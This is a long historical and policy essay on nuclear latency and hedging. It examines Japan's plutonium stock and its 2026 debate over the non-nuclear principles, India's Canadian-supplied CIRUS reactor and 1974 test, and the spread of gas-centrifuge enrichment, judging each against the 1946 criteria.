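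A better answer was that being able to make a bomb is different from deciding to make one, and Wohlstetter largely accepted this. He recalled that the British writer C. P. Snow had warned in 1960 that a dozen or more states might have the bomb in about six years. Only three more countries tested one in the 22 years after Britain's first test. Wohlstetter wrote that earlier forecasters had wrongly assumed that every country able to build a bomb would do so. His own projections therefore showed how close countries could come to a bomb under the existing rules, and did not predict how many would build one. Michael Krepon called the essay prescient in *Albert Wohlstetter on Proliferation* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). It was right about the rules, since a state could comply with all of them and still have enough plutonium for dozens of weapons.

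Wohlstetter wanted to make stockpiling such material a violation even if inspectors could account for every gram. Suppliers would sell low-enriched fuel on equal terms to any country that agreed not to acquire enrichment or reprocessing plants, and would take back the used fuel. This would have restored part of the 1946 line, but without the international authority that was supposed to make it fair. States that already had weapons would have kept their own plants, and countries that had joined the treaty partly because of Article IV could reasonably have objected. Exceptions for some friendly states also caused resentment. South Korea, which had dropped its plans for a reprocessing plant, complained that Washington treated Japan differently.

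## Latency, hedging and the nuclear threshold: Japan as the test

Wohlstetter worried about countries that obeyed every rule and still ended up close to a bomb. Specialists now have several terms for that position, but the terms mix the question of how quickly a country could build a weapon with the question of whether its government meant to get so close. Japan is a good test of these terms because experts still disagree about what to call it. It has separated plutonium from used reactor fuel since 1977, under full inspection, and has never built a weapon.

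### Capability and intent

Ariel Levite, then a senior official at the Israel Atomic Energy Commission, gave "hedging" its usual meaning in a 2003 essay, *Never Say Never Again*. While studying why governments give up nuclear weapons programs, he noticed that some had stopped work but kept the option. He defined hedging as a national strategy of keeping, or at least seeming to keep, the ability to make weapons fairly quickly with the country's own technology, within several weeks to a few years. He considered Japan the clearest example.

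That range covers very different countries. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, divided it more finely. Their scale combines the time a country would need with what its leaders are trying to do, and they describe it as a set of rough estimates.

| Position | What the country has | What its leaders want | Time to a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | General technical capacity | Nothing connected with weapons | More than 2 years |
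| Hedging | An option created on purpose, which it can still reverse | To keep the option open | More than 6 months |
| Threshold | Programs for fissile material, basic weaponization and delivery | To be able to build quickly, without building yet | About 3 to 6 months |
| Past the threshold | Finished parts of a weapon, not yet assembled | Weapons | Weeks, days or hours |

Levite and Dalton use "latency" only for capacity that a country builds up unintentionally, as a by-product of nuclear power or of some other military program. Most writers use it more broadly, for technical capacity of any origin. In the broad sense, a hedging state is also latent, and one cannot infer a country's motives from its latency.

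Levite and Dalton define a threshold state as one that could make at least one nuclear device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. Besides fissile material, it needs a weapon design, people who can build the weapon, a way of delivering it, armed forces able to handle it, and a policy for holding the option in reserve. A country may be far ahead in one of these areas and behind in another. They consider a country past the threshold once it has made the cores and other components, even if it hasn't assembled them, and give India and Pakistan in the 1990s as examples.

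They also require intent. The government must want to reach the threshold and have a program for getting there, a plan for moving quickly from there to a bomb, and some idea of how to use its position politically. A country that came within four months of a bomb without any of this would not be a threshold state by their definition.

According to Levite and Dalton, a country can reach the threshold without breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty forbids its members without nuclear weapons to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, but it does not define manufacture, so it is unsettled how much further a country could go before violating it. Levite and Dalton write that the negotiators knew the wording allowed a threshold capability. Some governments would renounce weapons only if they could keep the means of making them and leave the treaty at ninety days' notice, so the gap was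 one of the concessions needed to get them to join.

The scale works best when capability and intent rise together, as they did in Iran, which American officials and Levite and Dalton say became a threshold state. It works less well for a country with high capability and little visible intent, such as Japan. Levite and Dalton say Japan could probably develop nuclear weapons "within a matter of months", which would put it near the third row of the table. But they also find little public evidence that Tokyo has active plans for a weapons option, which would put it in the first row, where the time is more than two years.

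### Counting capable countries

Because intent is hard to observe, researchers who want to compare many countries usually measure capability alone. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants. They found that 31 countries had developed the capacity to build nuclear bombs at some time between 1939 and 2012, and that only 10 of them went on to acquire weapons.

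Earlier counts were much looser. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, traced several of them to their origins. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, cited estimates that 40 countries or more had the know-how to produce nuclear weapons, and added that this would matter if they had the fissile material. Greenpeace later claimed he had admitted that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons in several months. In 2006 ElBaradei warned of another 20 or 30 "virtual nuclear weapon States" if more countries acquired their own enrichment or reprocessing capabilities. Other writers quoted him as if there were already that many.

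Political scientists made a related mistake with better data. In 1984 Stephen Meyer used ten indicators, such as output of steel, nitric acid and electricity, to judge whether countries could build nuclear weapons. He could not measure a country's skill with explosives and electronics, so he checked whether it made cars, or assembled cars and made radios or televisions. He counted 34 capable states in 1982. Richard Stoll updated the list and counted 48 for 1992, partly because he assumed that any country could buy uranium.

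North Korea was not on Stoll's list of 48 countries, although it had already taken plutonium-bearing fuel out of its reactor at Yongbyon. In a later ranking by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, Trinidad and Tobago placed above North Korea in 2001, five years before the first North Korean nuclear test. Sagan argues that these studies measured how self-sufficient a weapons program could be in the long run. How soon a country could have a bomb depends first on whether it can get fissile material.

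Fuhrmann and Tkach's count, which came five years later, largely meets this objection because it starts with the plants that make the material. But a country with a small laboratory line adds as much to the total of 31 as one with a commercial plant. The count also leaves out stocks of material. South Africa dismantled its weapons in the 1990s but, according to Sagan, still held 450 to 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium under inspection in 2002, at least eighteen times the IAEA's significant quantity. The count also doesn't cover weapon design, delivery or intent.

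Sagan doubted that any single number could measure a country's nuclear latency. Countries that start from the same technical position will take different lengths of time to develop nuclear weapons, because their governments differ in how urgently they act, how united and well run they are, and what they want. Outsiders often say that Japan would need six months to a year, but Sagan reports that an internal Japanese government study, made after North Korea's 2006 test, estimated three to five years.

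The two estimates differ mainly in their assumptions about what Japan would build. The Japanese study allowed for a breeder reactor (a type that makes more plutonium than it consumes), a larger reprocessing plant and a prototype warhead small enough for a missile. A single crude device would take less time but would be of little use against North Korea. A claim that Japan is some number of months from the bomb therefore means little unless it specifies the type of bomb.

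### Tokai, Rokkasho and the plutonium stock

Japan's Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955 limited nuclear energy to peaceful purposes. In 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, under which Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. The Diet, Japan's parliament, endorsed the principles by resolution in 1971.

While Sato was stating this policy, a group of academics commissioned by the cabinet's intelligence office was studying the option of building nuclear weapons. In two secret reports, written in 1968 and 1970, they concluded that Japan could make a small number of plutonium weapons, but that a real nuclear force would cost too much, alarm neighboring countries and leave Japan isolated. The newspaper Asahi Shimbun revealed the study in 1994.

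A Foreign Ministry paper of September 1969 went further, advising that Japan should stay without nuclear weapons for the time being but take care "to maintain always and not to restrict the economic and technological potential" to produce them. The translation is from *Japan one step from crossing nuclear red line*, an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The piece calls this policy an undeclared fourth principle. The ministry's paper describes hedging almost exactly as Levite later defined it, but it shows only what one ministry thought in one year.

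Japan was then preparing to build its first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, northeast of Tokyo. Much of its reactor fuel came from the United States, and Japan needed American consent to reprocess it under the two countries' nuclear agreement. The plant was nearly ready in April 1977, when President Jimmy Carter postponed commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely and tried to persuade other countries to do the same.

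Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda's government objected strongly. Japan had almost no oil or uranium of its own and expected recycled plutonium to become a major source of energy. It had also ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty only the year before, on the understanding that members kept their right to civilian technology.

In September 1977 the two governments compromised. Tokai could reprocess up to 99 tonnes of fuel over two years, and Japan would look for ways to avoid producing pure plutonium. It later adopted a method that left the plutonium mixed with uranium. The mixture was somewhat harder to use in a weapon, but it was not denatured in the 1946 sense, because chemists can separate plutonium from uranium. Washington extended its consent several times, and in a new agreement that took effect in 1988 it approved Japanese reprocessing in advance for thirty years. The agreement remains in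 force.

Tokai was a small plant, and its operator decided in 2014 to close it. Its replacement, at Rokkasho in the far north of Japan's main island, is much larger. It is designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of used fuel a year and separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium, roughly a thousand of the IAEA's significant quantities. Construction began in 1993. In August 2024 the operator postponed completion for the 27th time, to the fiscal year ending in March 2027.

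Japan has still accumulated a large stock of plutonium. Global Times, citing a Cabinet Office report of August 2026, puts it at about 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025 and says this would be enough for some 5,500 warheads. The arithmetic is right if a warhead takes the agency's 8 kilograms, but the total includes plutonium held abroad. In the declarations of the preceding years, about four-fifths of the stock was in Britain and France, which had reprocessed Japanese fuel under contract, and a Japanese government that wanted a bomb could hardly expect them to return it. The remaining 9 tonnes or so, held in Japan, would still come to more than a thousand significant quantities.

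Under the March 1946 criteria, none of this counts as a safe activity that later proved dangerous, because the board had listed reprocessing as dangerous from the start.

### What inspectors can and cannot settle

Japan has accepted inspection more fully than most countries. All its nuclear material has been under IAEA safeguards since the late 1970s. In 1999 it accepted the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared work. Since 2004 the agency has regularly concluded that all nuclear material in Japan remains in peaceful use. The agency and the Japanese authorities share an on-site laboratory at Rokkasho, and they plan to have inspectors present whenever the plant is running.

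Accounting for plutonium at this scale is difficult even when everyone cooperates. In January 2003 Japanese officials said that Tokai had accounted for about 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected since 1977, a shortfall of more than 25 significant quantities. A few months later they reduced the figure to 59 kilograms and attributed most of the difference to plutonium left in waste and errors in earlier calculations. Nobody found evidence of diversion. At Rokkasho, a 1 percent error in measuring a full year's output would be about 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so the agency also relies on cameras, continuous monitoring and on-site inspectors.

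Levite and Dalton point out that the IAEA has no routine authority to investigate weapon design, missiles or military planning, and that no other international body has such a mandate. Inspectors can therefore account for every gram of Japanese plutonium without learning whether Japan is hedging.

### Unintended latency or hedging?

People who see Japan's latency as unintended argue that its plutonium stock grew because the plan for using it failed. Japan chose reprocessing in the 1950s, when most countries with nuclear ambitions expected uranium to run short, and planned to burn the plutonium in breeder reactors. The prototype breeder, Monju, had a serious sodium leak in 1995 and hardly ran again before the government decided in 2016 to scrap it. The 2011 accident at Fukushima also led to the shutdown of the ordinary reactors that could have used some of the plutonium.

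Stopping the project would also have been awkward. Aomori, the prefecture where Rokkasho stands, accepted used fuel from the whole country on the understanding that the plant would reprocess it, and was promised that the fuel would go elsewhere if the project failed. Utilities with full storage pools had good reason to keep the project going, regardless of anyone's views on weapons.

Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, gives a more general reason for caution. He argues that intelligence agencies and scholars have often seen a desire for nuclear weapons where little or none existed, because they did not seriously consider other motives for the same activity. This is slightly hard to reconcile with his earlier choice of Japan as the leading example of hedging.

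The argument that Japan is hedging rests on statements by Japanese officials and politicians. Besides the Foreign Ministry paper, the best-known example comes from Shigeru Ishiba, a former defense minister who later became prime minister. In 2011, when many Japanese wanted to give up nuclear power after Fukushima, he said he did not want Japan to have nuclear weapons, but that it should keep its reactors because they would allow it to make a warhead quickly. He called this ability a tacit deterrent. Supporters of this reading also ask why a government would keep paying for a plant that was decades late and made expensive fuel, unless it valued something besides the fuel.

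The cost argument is weaker than it looks, since governments keep many late and expensive projects going for ordinary political reasons. The statements are stronger evidence, but they show only that some people valued the option, not that anyone built the plants to create it. Sagan borrows the scholar Itty Abraham's phrase "nuclear ambivalence" for governments whose leaders are undecided or divided, and it seems to fit Japan better than either simple account. The energy ministry and the utilities could want reprocessing for fuel while a few diplomats and defense politicians were glad of the by-product.

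Better evidence would help to separate the two. Levite and Dalton suggest three questions to add to the inspectors' usual checks:

- Does each activity match its stated peaceful purpose in scale and timing?
- Do separate activities fit together into a known route to a weapon?
- Does the program have the ordinary features of a civilian one, such as safety regulation and insurance?

The size of Japan's plutonium stock counts against the energy explanation. In 2018, in response to foreign criticism, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission promised to reduce the stock and not to let it exceed its level at the time, about 47 tonnes. If the Rokkasho plant opens and produces plutonium faster than reactors can use it, the energy explanation will become much weaker. If the government idled this new and very expensive plant to keep its promise, that would be good evidence against hedging.

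On the second question, no public evidence shows Japan doing work that would be a sign of hedging, such as experiments with plutonium metal, tests of the explosives used to set off a bomb, or warhead work for a missile. Japan has advanced rockets, but it also uses them to launch satellites. On the third question, Japan looks much like other countries with civilian nuclear power.

Documents could settle more than these observations can. They might show whether defense officials had a say when the government approved Tokai, Rokkasho or Monju, and whether anyone chose a more expensive design to keep a weapons option open. The 1968 and 1970 reports advised against a nuclear force, which suggests there was no such motive, but officials can study an option either to reject it or to keep it open. On present evidence Japan is latent in the broad sense, with a hedge that some officials have welcomed.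 Global Times calls it a threshold state "in terms of technological capabilities". Levite and Dalton's definition also requires a program and a plan, and nobody has produced evidence of either.

### The review of the non-nuclear principles in 2026

Japanese policy became less settled in 2026. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government planned to revise the country's three main security documents by the end of the year, including the National Security Strategy, which currently commits Japan to the non-nuclear principles. Before taking office, Takaichi had long wanted to change the third principle, which keeps nuclear weapons out of the country. On 14 October she told parliament that her government still upheld the principles but that there was "still room for discussion" about their wording, according to *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026), a summary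 of Japanese press reports by the Chinese state agency Xinhua. Her defense minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, had been saying since July that Japan should discuss nuclear policy "without taboo".

The immediate issue was a nuclear-armed cruise missile that the United States is developing for its submarines and expects to deploy after 2032. Those submarines might call at the American naval base in Yokosuka, and the newspaper Mainichi Shimbun named this as one reason for the review, according to Xinhua's *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026). Mainichi also quoted a source in the Japan Innovation Party, Takaichi's coalition partner, who said her office had urged the party to go further in questioning the principles than her own party could.

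By November the government was leaning toward keeping the three principles but adding an explicit exception to let nuclear weapons enter Japan in an emergency. The idea had a precedent in March 2010, when the foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, told parliament that if Japan's security depended on letting an American ship with nuclear weapons make a temporary port call, the government would have to decide and then explain itself to the public. A senior official cited in Xinhua's *Senior Japanese official calls for allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies* (2026) wanted the new documents to state the exception openly. Takaichi had already ruled out joint nuclear missions with American weapons stationed in Japan, according to the Russian newspaper MK.ru's *Япония сказала Вашингтону нет по ядерным миссиям* (2026), which also put average public support for the principles at over 70 percent.

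None of this makes Japan more able to build a bomb, and the principles against possessing and producing nuclear weapons were to stay. Letting American weapons in would, if anything, suggest that Tokyo still preferred American protection to its own arsenal. Levite and Dalton count security guarantees among the main reasons countries stepped back from nuclear weapons. They expect allies who lose confidence in those guarantees to reconsider the threshold, as many South Korean politicians already do. A government that asks for nuclear-armed ships in an emergency may be trying to strengthen that confidence or preparing the public for its loss.

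Koizumi's other proposal, for nuclear-powered submarines, bears more directly on latency. Global Times' *LDP floats nuclear-powered submarine plan, sparking concerns over Japan's remilitarization* (2026) cites a November Kyodo News report that the draft documents would "launch consideration" of such submarines and "reach a conclusion at an early stage". Since a state may withdraw submarine fuel from ordinary safeguards, a Japanese fleet could create a stock of enriched uranium that inspectors see less of. How much this mattered would depend on the fuel's enrichment level and who made it. Berliner Zeitung's *Japans Verteidigungsminister rüttelt an dem Atomwaffen-Verbot seines Landes* (2026) points out a legal obstacle, that the Atomic Energy Basic Act still limits nuclear energy to peaceful purposes. If the government amended that law for submarines, it would remove one of the domestic barriers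 that supporters of the unintended-latency reading rely on.

### Deterrence without weapons

If Ishiba was right that reactors can act as a tacit deterrent, Japan already gets some of the benefit of a bomb without having one. Fuhrmann and Tkach reported preliminary evidence from many countries that states with nuclear latency were less likely than others to be the targets of militarized disputes, meaning threats, displays or uses of force.

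Fuhrmann has since developed the idea into a theory of latent deterrence, most fully in his book *Influence without Arms* (2024). He describes three ways a country without nuclear weapons might deter a rival through its capacity to build them. It can threaten to build the bomb, which would itself be a lasting setback for the rival. It can threaten a delayed attack, building weapons during a war and then using them. Or it can benefit from the rival's doubt about whether it already has a weapon.

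For such a threat to work, at least three conditions must hold. The country must be able to build a weapon soon enough to affect the dispute. The stakes must be high enough that the rival believes the country's leaders would accept the resulting sanctions and isolation. And the country must convince the rival that it will hold back if left alone, because a rival that expects it to build the bomb anyway has nothing to gain by behaving well and may prefer to attack first. Levite and Dalton think a distant hedging option does little to make the threat credible, and that a threat without reassurance could provoke the steps it was meant to prevent.

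As a country gets closer to a bomb, its threat to build one becomes more believable, but it also becomes harder to persuade others that it will stop. Iran reached the threshold and was bombed in 2025 and again in 2026. Its government may have deterred some attacks before then, but nobody can observe attacks that did not happen. Deterrence is also hard to measure statistically, because countries that can afford enrichment or reprocessing plants tend to have strong armies or powerful allies, which may be what kept their rivals away.

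The historical record also gives some reason to doubt that standing at the threshold brings most of the benefits of the bomb with fewer drawbacks. If it did, more governments should have chosen to stay there. Levite and Dalton find that most governments that considered it gave up or turned back, and a few went on to build weapons. They offer several explanations, including the expense of maintaining a credible threshold program and the fear that such a program would be hard to stop.

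Japan is a poor case for testing the theory, because the United States has promised to defend it since before it had any plutonium. Its nuclear-armed neighbors have much more reason to fear American forces than a Japanese bomb that might take a year to build, or three to five years if it has to fit on a missile. But they do pay attention to the plutonium. Global Times cites Japan's 44.4 tonnes, along with its submarines and long-range missile technology, as evidence that it is preparing to arm, so any deterrence the stock provides comes with suspicion that Japan's clean inspection record has not removed.

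## Research reactors and India's 1974 test

India separated the plutonium for its 1974 test in a plant that no foreign inspector had the right to enter, whereas Japan has separated plutonium under full inspection for decades without building a weapon. India carried out the test under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied as development aid, on condition that India use it only for peaceful purposes. The Indian government said it had kept this promise because the explosion was peaceful.

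### From aid project to plutonium

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who founded India's nuclear program, looked for technology in as many countries as he could. Sarkar (2022) argues in *Ploughshares and Swords* that Bhabha and his colleagues did this to keep their freedom of action, and that they deliberately chose equipment that could serve both economic development and defense. Canada wanted a foothold in the Indian reactor market.

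Canada and India signed an agreement on 28 April 1956. According to an archive summary, *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada would supply a research reactor of the same type as its own NRX and train people to run it, and India would provide the site, labor and local materials. The Canadian money came through the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth development aid program. DiaNuke's *Exporting Disaster*, a hostile account of Canadian reactor sales, puts the total cost at about $17 million, of which Canada paid $9.5 million.

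The reactor also needed heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and lets a reactor run on natural uranium. Canada had little to spare, so the United States supplied almost twenty tonnes, according to Anderson's *Slow Release*, an essay about his decades of work in nuclear archives. The reactor became known as CIRUS, for Canada, India, Reactor and United States. It started up in 1960 and reached full power in 1963.

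India needed a reprocessing plant to use the plutonium in the spent fuel. In 1959 Bhabha bought the designs for one from Vitro International, an American firm whose predecessor had worked on reprocessing plants for the US weapons program. Congress had opened much of the field to private companies in 1954, and Sarkar describes the sale as legitimate and uncontroversial at the time. Indian engineers built the plant at Trombay, near Bombay, where CIRUS also stood, and it began operating in 1964.

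Bhabha had an economic argument for wanting plutonium. India has little uranium but much thorium, and he planned a series of reactors in which plutonium from the early ones would fuel later ones, until India could run reactors on thorium. Japan made a similar argument for its plant at Tokai. Sarkar points out that Bhabha's plan gave India an official peaceful reason to separate plutonium that could equally well be used in a weapon.

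### Promises without inspectors

Nobody was responsible for checking India's 1956 promise because the IAEA did not exist yet. But the agreement left the fuel supply to be settled later, which gave Canada a second chance to ask for inspections.

Canada and India settled the matter in a letter of 6 February 1960 from the Canadian High Commissioner in New Delhi to Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru, and they kept the letter secret. That April a Canadian diplomat let an American official read it but not keep a copy. The official's notes survive in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960).

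Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements, and India would use them, and any plutonium they produced, only for peaceful purposes. India would keep the records and audit the fuel itself once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two countries would then have to write the report together. The audits would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel. The drafters acknowledged that separating it out was impossible, because the reactor would also contain Indian fuel and nobody could tell which fuel had produced which plutonium.

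The American official said he thought Canada had no safeguards. The Canadian diplomat replied off the record that he too disagreed completely with the arrangement. He said Canada had been too deeply committed by the time the question of safeguards came up, and that if it had insisted on them, India would have finished the reactor alone with its own fuel. The Canadians feared that the reactor would then fail and damage their reputation.

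The Trombay reprocessing plant had no safeguards, because India had built it and Vitro had sold only the designs. Bhabha opposed international safeguards in general, complaining that the IAEA's rules would put countries that asked for its help under "an infinite chain of control", while countries that needed no help would escape. He had a point, since the countries that already had bombs were among those that needed no help.

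### What "peaceful" covered

The idea of a peaceful nuclear explosion was originally American. From 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission ran a program called Plowshare, which studied whether nuclear explosives could dig canals and harbors or release natural gas. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has an article on sharing the benefits of such explosions, but it forbids members without nuclear weapons to make any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose. India refused to sign the treaty, arguing that it discriminated against countries without nuclear weapons.

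In October 1965, a year after China's first nuclear test, a CIA estimate that Sarkar quotes discussed the possibility of "an Indian Plowshare program". India could test a device and gain prestige while maintaining that it had neither made weapons nor broken its agreement with Canada. India did roughly this in 1974.

The suppliers had time to object before the 1974 test. In June 1968 Canadian inspectors visiting CIRUS found that India had removed some fuel early enough for its plutonium to be weapons-grade, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India’s nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022), a report on declassified American records. The inspectors thought the reactor could produce up to 12 kilograms of plutonium a year. Late in 1970 the United States told India that it would not accept the use of CIRUS plutonium in any explosive as peaceful. India replied that it did not intend to develop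 weapons but was free to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose.

Canada became worried when India stopped releasing figures on its plutonium production. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Post-Mortem on 1974 Indian Test Criticized Intelligence Community Performance* (2011). The disagreement was therefore in the open well before the test. India considered a nuclear explosion peaceful if its purpose was peaceful, such as moving earth. Canada and the United States thought no nuclear explosive could be peaceful, because a device that moves earth can also destroy a city.

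Two hours after the explosion, India's foreign secretary, Kewal Singh, told David Schneider, the senior American diplomat in New Delhi that day, about the test. Schneider (1974), in *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*, reported that Singh said India wanted to keep up with the technology for uses such as mining and earth moving. Singh added that India was absolutely opposed to military uses and could not afford them. Schneider answered that his government did not believe anyone could tell peaceful explosions from military ones.

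In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a separate cable to his ambassador, Schneider (1974) reviewed the legal position. India had promised in 1956 to use the American heavy water in "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". If the plutonium came from CIRUS, he wrote, the United States had a problem with India, which did not accept the American interpretation. In 1973, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had said that India was studying peaceful uses, including the geological aspects of nuclear explosions, and Schneider concluded that there had been "no dissimulation" by Indian officials.

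India broke no safeguards agreement, because no agreement gave inspectors control over the plutonium. It may have broken its 1956 promises about how it would use the reactor and the heavy water, but those promises did not define "peaceful". The suppliers told India what they meant by the word before the test, but more than ten years after the agreements, and one party to a contract can't normally add a definition to it by sending a letter. It was also hard for the Americans to argue that the phrase "peaceful nuclear explosion" made no sense, since they had spent years trying to develop such explosions themselves.

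Later evidence counts against Singh's account. India now admits it tested a weapon design in 1974, according to Joseph Cirincione, an American nonproliferation specialist whom the Pakistani newspaper Dawn cited in 2006. Singh's claim about the cost is also doubtful. George Perkovich, who wrote a standard history of the Indian program, estimated the cost at about $220 million over five years, according to the Indian magazine Frontline. However, the National Security Archive says that India did not decide to produce nuclear weapons until the 1980s. The test was therefore probably a demonstration that India could build a bomb, and its leaders postponed the decision to build more.

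Foreign governments could only guess when the test would come. Perkovich conjectures that support for a device had solidified by late 1971 and that Gandhi approved the final preparations in September 1972. In August 1972, American intelligence agencies saw a roughly even chance that India would decide to test. In January 1974, the American embassy thought an early test less likely than in previous years. Under the 1946 plan, India's ownership of plants for making and separating plutonium would itself have been the warning, a decade before the test.

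Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India after the test, and the exporting countries set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The American government was milder in public, partly because of its own role. Anderson found that American diplomats tried for months to keep the heavy water out of the discussion. Paul Leventhal, then a Senate staff member, later recalled that the Atomic Energy Commission phoned him the day after the test to say the United States had no official connection with CIRUS. It took him two years to establish that this was false. Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, publicly blamed a Canadian reactor without "appropriate safeguards", according to *Canada’s plutonium mishap in India was 50 years ago this week*, by the campaign group Artistes pour la Paix. In private he admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, according to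 a summary of the *Memorandum of Conversation* (1974).

### CIRUS by the criteria of 1946

The natural uranium in CIRUS could not be used directly in a bomb, so whether the reactor counts as safe under the 1946 criteria depends on its power and plutonium output. It clearly fails on both. Its power of 40 megawatts was well above the IAEA's later threshold of 25, and 12 kilograms of plutonium a year would be one and a half significant quantities.

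Soon after the test, Canadian officials estimated that India had obtained between 50 and 100 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium from the Trombay reactor, or roughly six to twelve significant quantities. They called this close to a guess, and the official responsible thought the true figure was near the top of the range or above it. The estimate appears in a cable from the embassy in Ottawa to the State Department (1974).

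The 1946 list of dangerous activities also included the other steps toward the explosion. India ran CIRUS partly on its own uranium, separated the plutonium in a national plant and did its own research on explosives.

### "Research" as a label

The governments involved in CIRUS relied on the word "research" and on a promise about the reactor's purpose, neither of which limited how much plutonium it could produce. Nobody applied the 1946 criteria to CIRUS, so the case does not show that the criteria failed.

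Calling CIRUS a research reactor was accurate, and Indian scientists learned a great deal from it before it closed in 2010. But "research" describes only the owner's stated purpose, and the board had asked what a reactor could do regardless of its owner's intentions. Two reactors used for the same experiments can differ enormously in how much plutonium they make.

DiaNuke's report claims that Canada built NRX, the model for CIRUS, to produce plutonium for American weapons. That may be too simple, but the Ottawa cable supports part of it. Canadian officials judged the quality of India's plutonium by the specifications once used for purchases of NRX plutonium, which they assumed still described top-grade weapons material. Canada therefore already knew this type of reactor as a source of such material when it offered one to India for research. Taiwan later acquired a reactor of the same family.

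The board's wording may have contributed a little to the confusion. Its safe list describes small reactors as research tools, while its dangerous list mentions reactors "for making plutonium". Someone who remembered the lists but not the definitions might have classed CIRUS as safe because of its stated purpose, but the definitions do not allow that. In any case, the Canadian diplomat's explanation in 1960 was about reputation and hard bargaining, and he did not claim that the reactor was physically harmless.

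The term "power reactor" could mislead in the same way. In 1998 a Canadian minister told Parliament that India had not used CANDU technology, Canada's power-reactor design, to produce its first nuclear weapon, according to openparliament.ca. This may well be right about the device itself, but in 1974 Canadian inspectors had privately told the American embassy that they believed India's CANDU station in Rajasthan had added at least some weapons-grade plutonium to India's stock. They knew of several fuel bundles that had come out of the reactor much earlier than an operator interested only in electricity would have wanted.

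### A reactor that fits the safe class

India also had a research reactor that comes close to what the board had in mind. Apsara, a one-megawatt reactor at Trombay, started up in August 1956 and was the first in Asia outside the Soviet Union. Britain provided the drawings and six kilograms of enriched uranium fuel, and France provided more fuel. Even if the British fuel had been pure uranium-235, it would have been less than a quarter of a significant quantity. If Apsara had produced as much plutonium per unit of power as CIRUS, it would have made about 0.3 kilograms a year and taken more than 25 years to reach one significant quantity. Its real output was probably much lower because its fuel was enriched.

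Apsara still helped India's nuclear program in ways that matter for weapons. Indian engineers built it from the British drawings, and Sarkar describes how this gave them experience they could use on later projects. A working reactor is also a reason to send people abroad for training and to order fuel, instruments and materials. Between 1955 and 1974 more than 1,100 Indian scientists trained at American facilities, according to the policy website Foreign Policy In Focus. Sarkar reports that the United States sold India heavy water for another small reactor, ZERLINA, which had no safeguards because India had built it.

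The 1946 definition excludes contributions of this kind. The board probably knew this and accepted it, because it relied on the international authority to keep the uranium and plutonium out of national hands. India had the trained people and could also make the plutonium.

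## Enrichment know-how and the spread of the centrifuge

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, and foreign governments knew about both. Enrichment, the other route to a bomb, looked just as hard to hide in 1946. The board reserved enrichment "by any methods now known to us" for the international authority, and the working plants it knew were the enormous ones at Oak Ridge. The gas centrifuge later made it possible to enrich uranium for a bomb in a building of ordinary size. Centrifuge know-how then spread from country to country, often through people who had learned it in lawful jobs.

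Centrifuge enrichment was already a known method in March 1946, so the words "now known" put it on the list of dangerous activities. By the board's definition, an entirely new method would have been dangerous too. American scientists had worked on the centrifuge during the war. The machine spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the heavier isotope from the lighter one, much as a dairy separator takes cream from milk. General Groves, who later sat on Acheson's committee, stopped the work partly because the trial machines kept breaking down. He chose gaseous diffusion, which was expensive but more reliable.

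A plant that makes only reactor fuel still falls under the definition. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr 2015), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes a closed congressional hearing in August 1960. George Kolstad of the US Atomic Energy Commission testified that a plant of 10,000 centrifuges could make low-enriched fuel or, after "changing the plumbing", uranium for weapons. This change is a fair example of what the board meant by a subtle alteration.

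The board was right that enrichment is dangerous but too confident that others would notice a forbidden plant, which is a warning only once someone has found it.

### From Oak Ridge to a school cafeteria

Each separation step enriches uranium only slightly, so a plant has to repeat the step many times, which is why the wartime plants were so large. Oak Ridge used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit, according to R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025). By the 1960s, Kemp writes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

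American officials had similar figures much earlier. In February 1960 Union Carbide, the company that ran Oak Ridge for the government, estimated that a small centrifuge plant would need about four megawatts of power. A diffusion plant would need hundreds of megawatts, perhaps thousands. Part of this gap is due to scale, but the centrifuge plant's low power demand still removed one of the main signs an intelligence agency could look for. In the study, published by the National Security Archive, the company concluded that it "would not be too difficult" to build a small secret plant for a few weapons.

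A year later A. E. Cameron, a chemist at Oak Ridge, considered how inspectors might enforce a ban on producing fissile material. He thought the chances of finding a hidden centrifuge plant were "very poor" because it would be small, use little power and hold little uranium. He was less worried about the electromagnetic method, which had helped make the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, because he thought it too inefficient to attract anyone. He had assumed that other governments would care as much about efficiency as his own did, but Iraq chose the method for its weapons program in the 1980s.

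### Zippe's return and the attempt at secrecy

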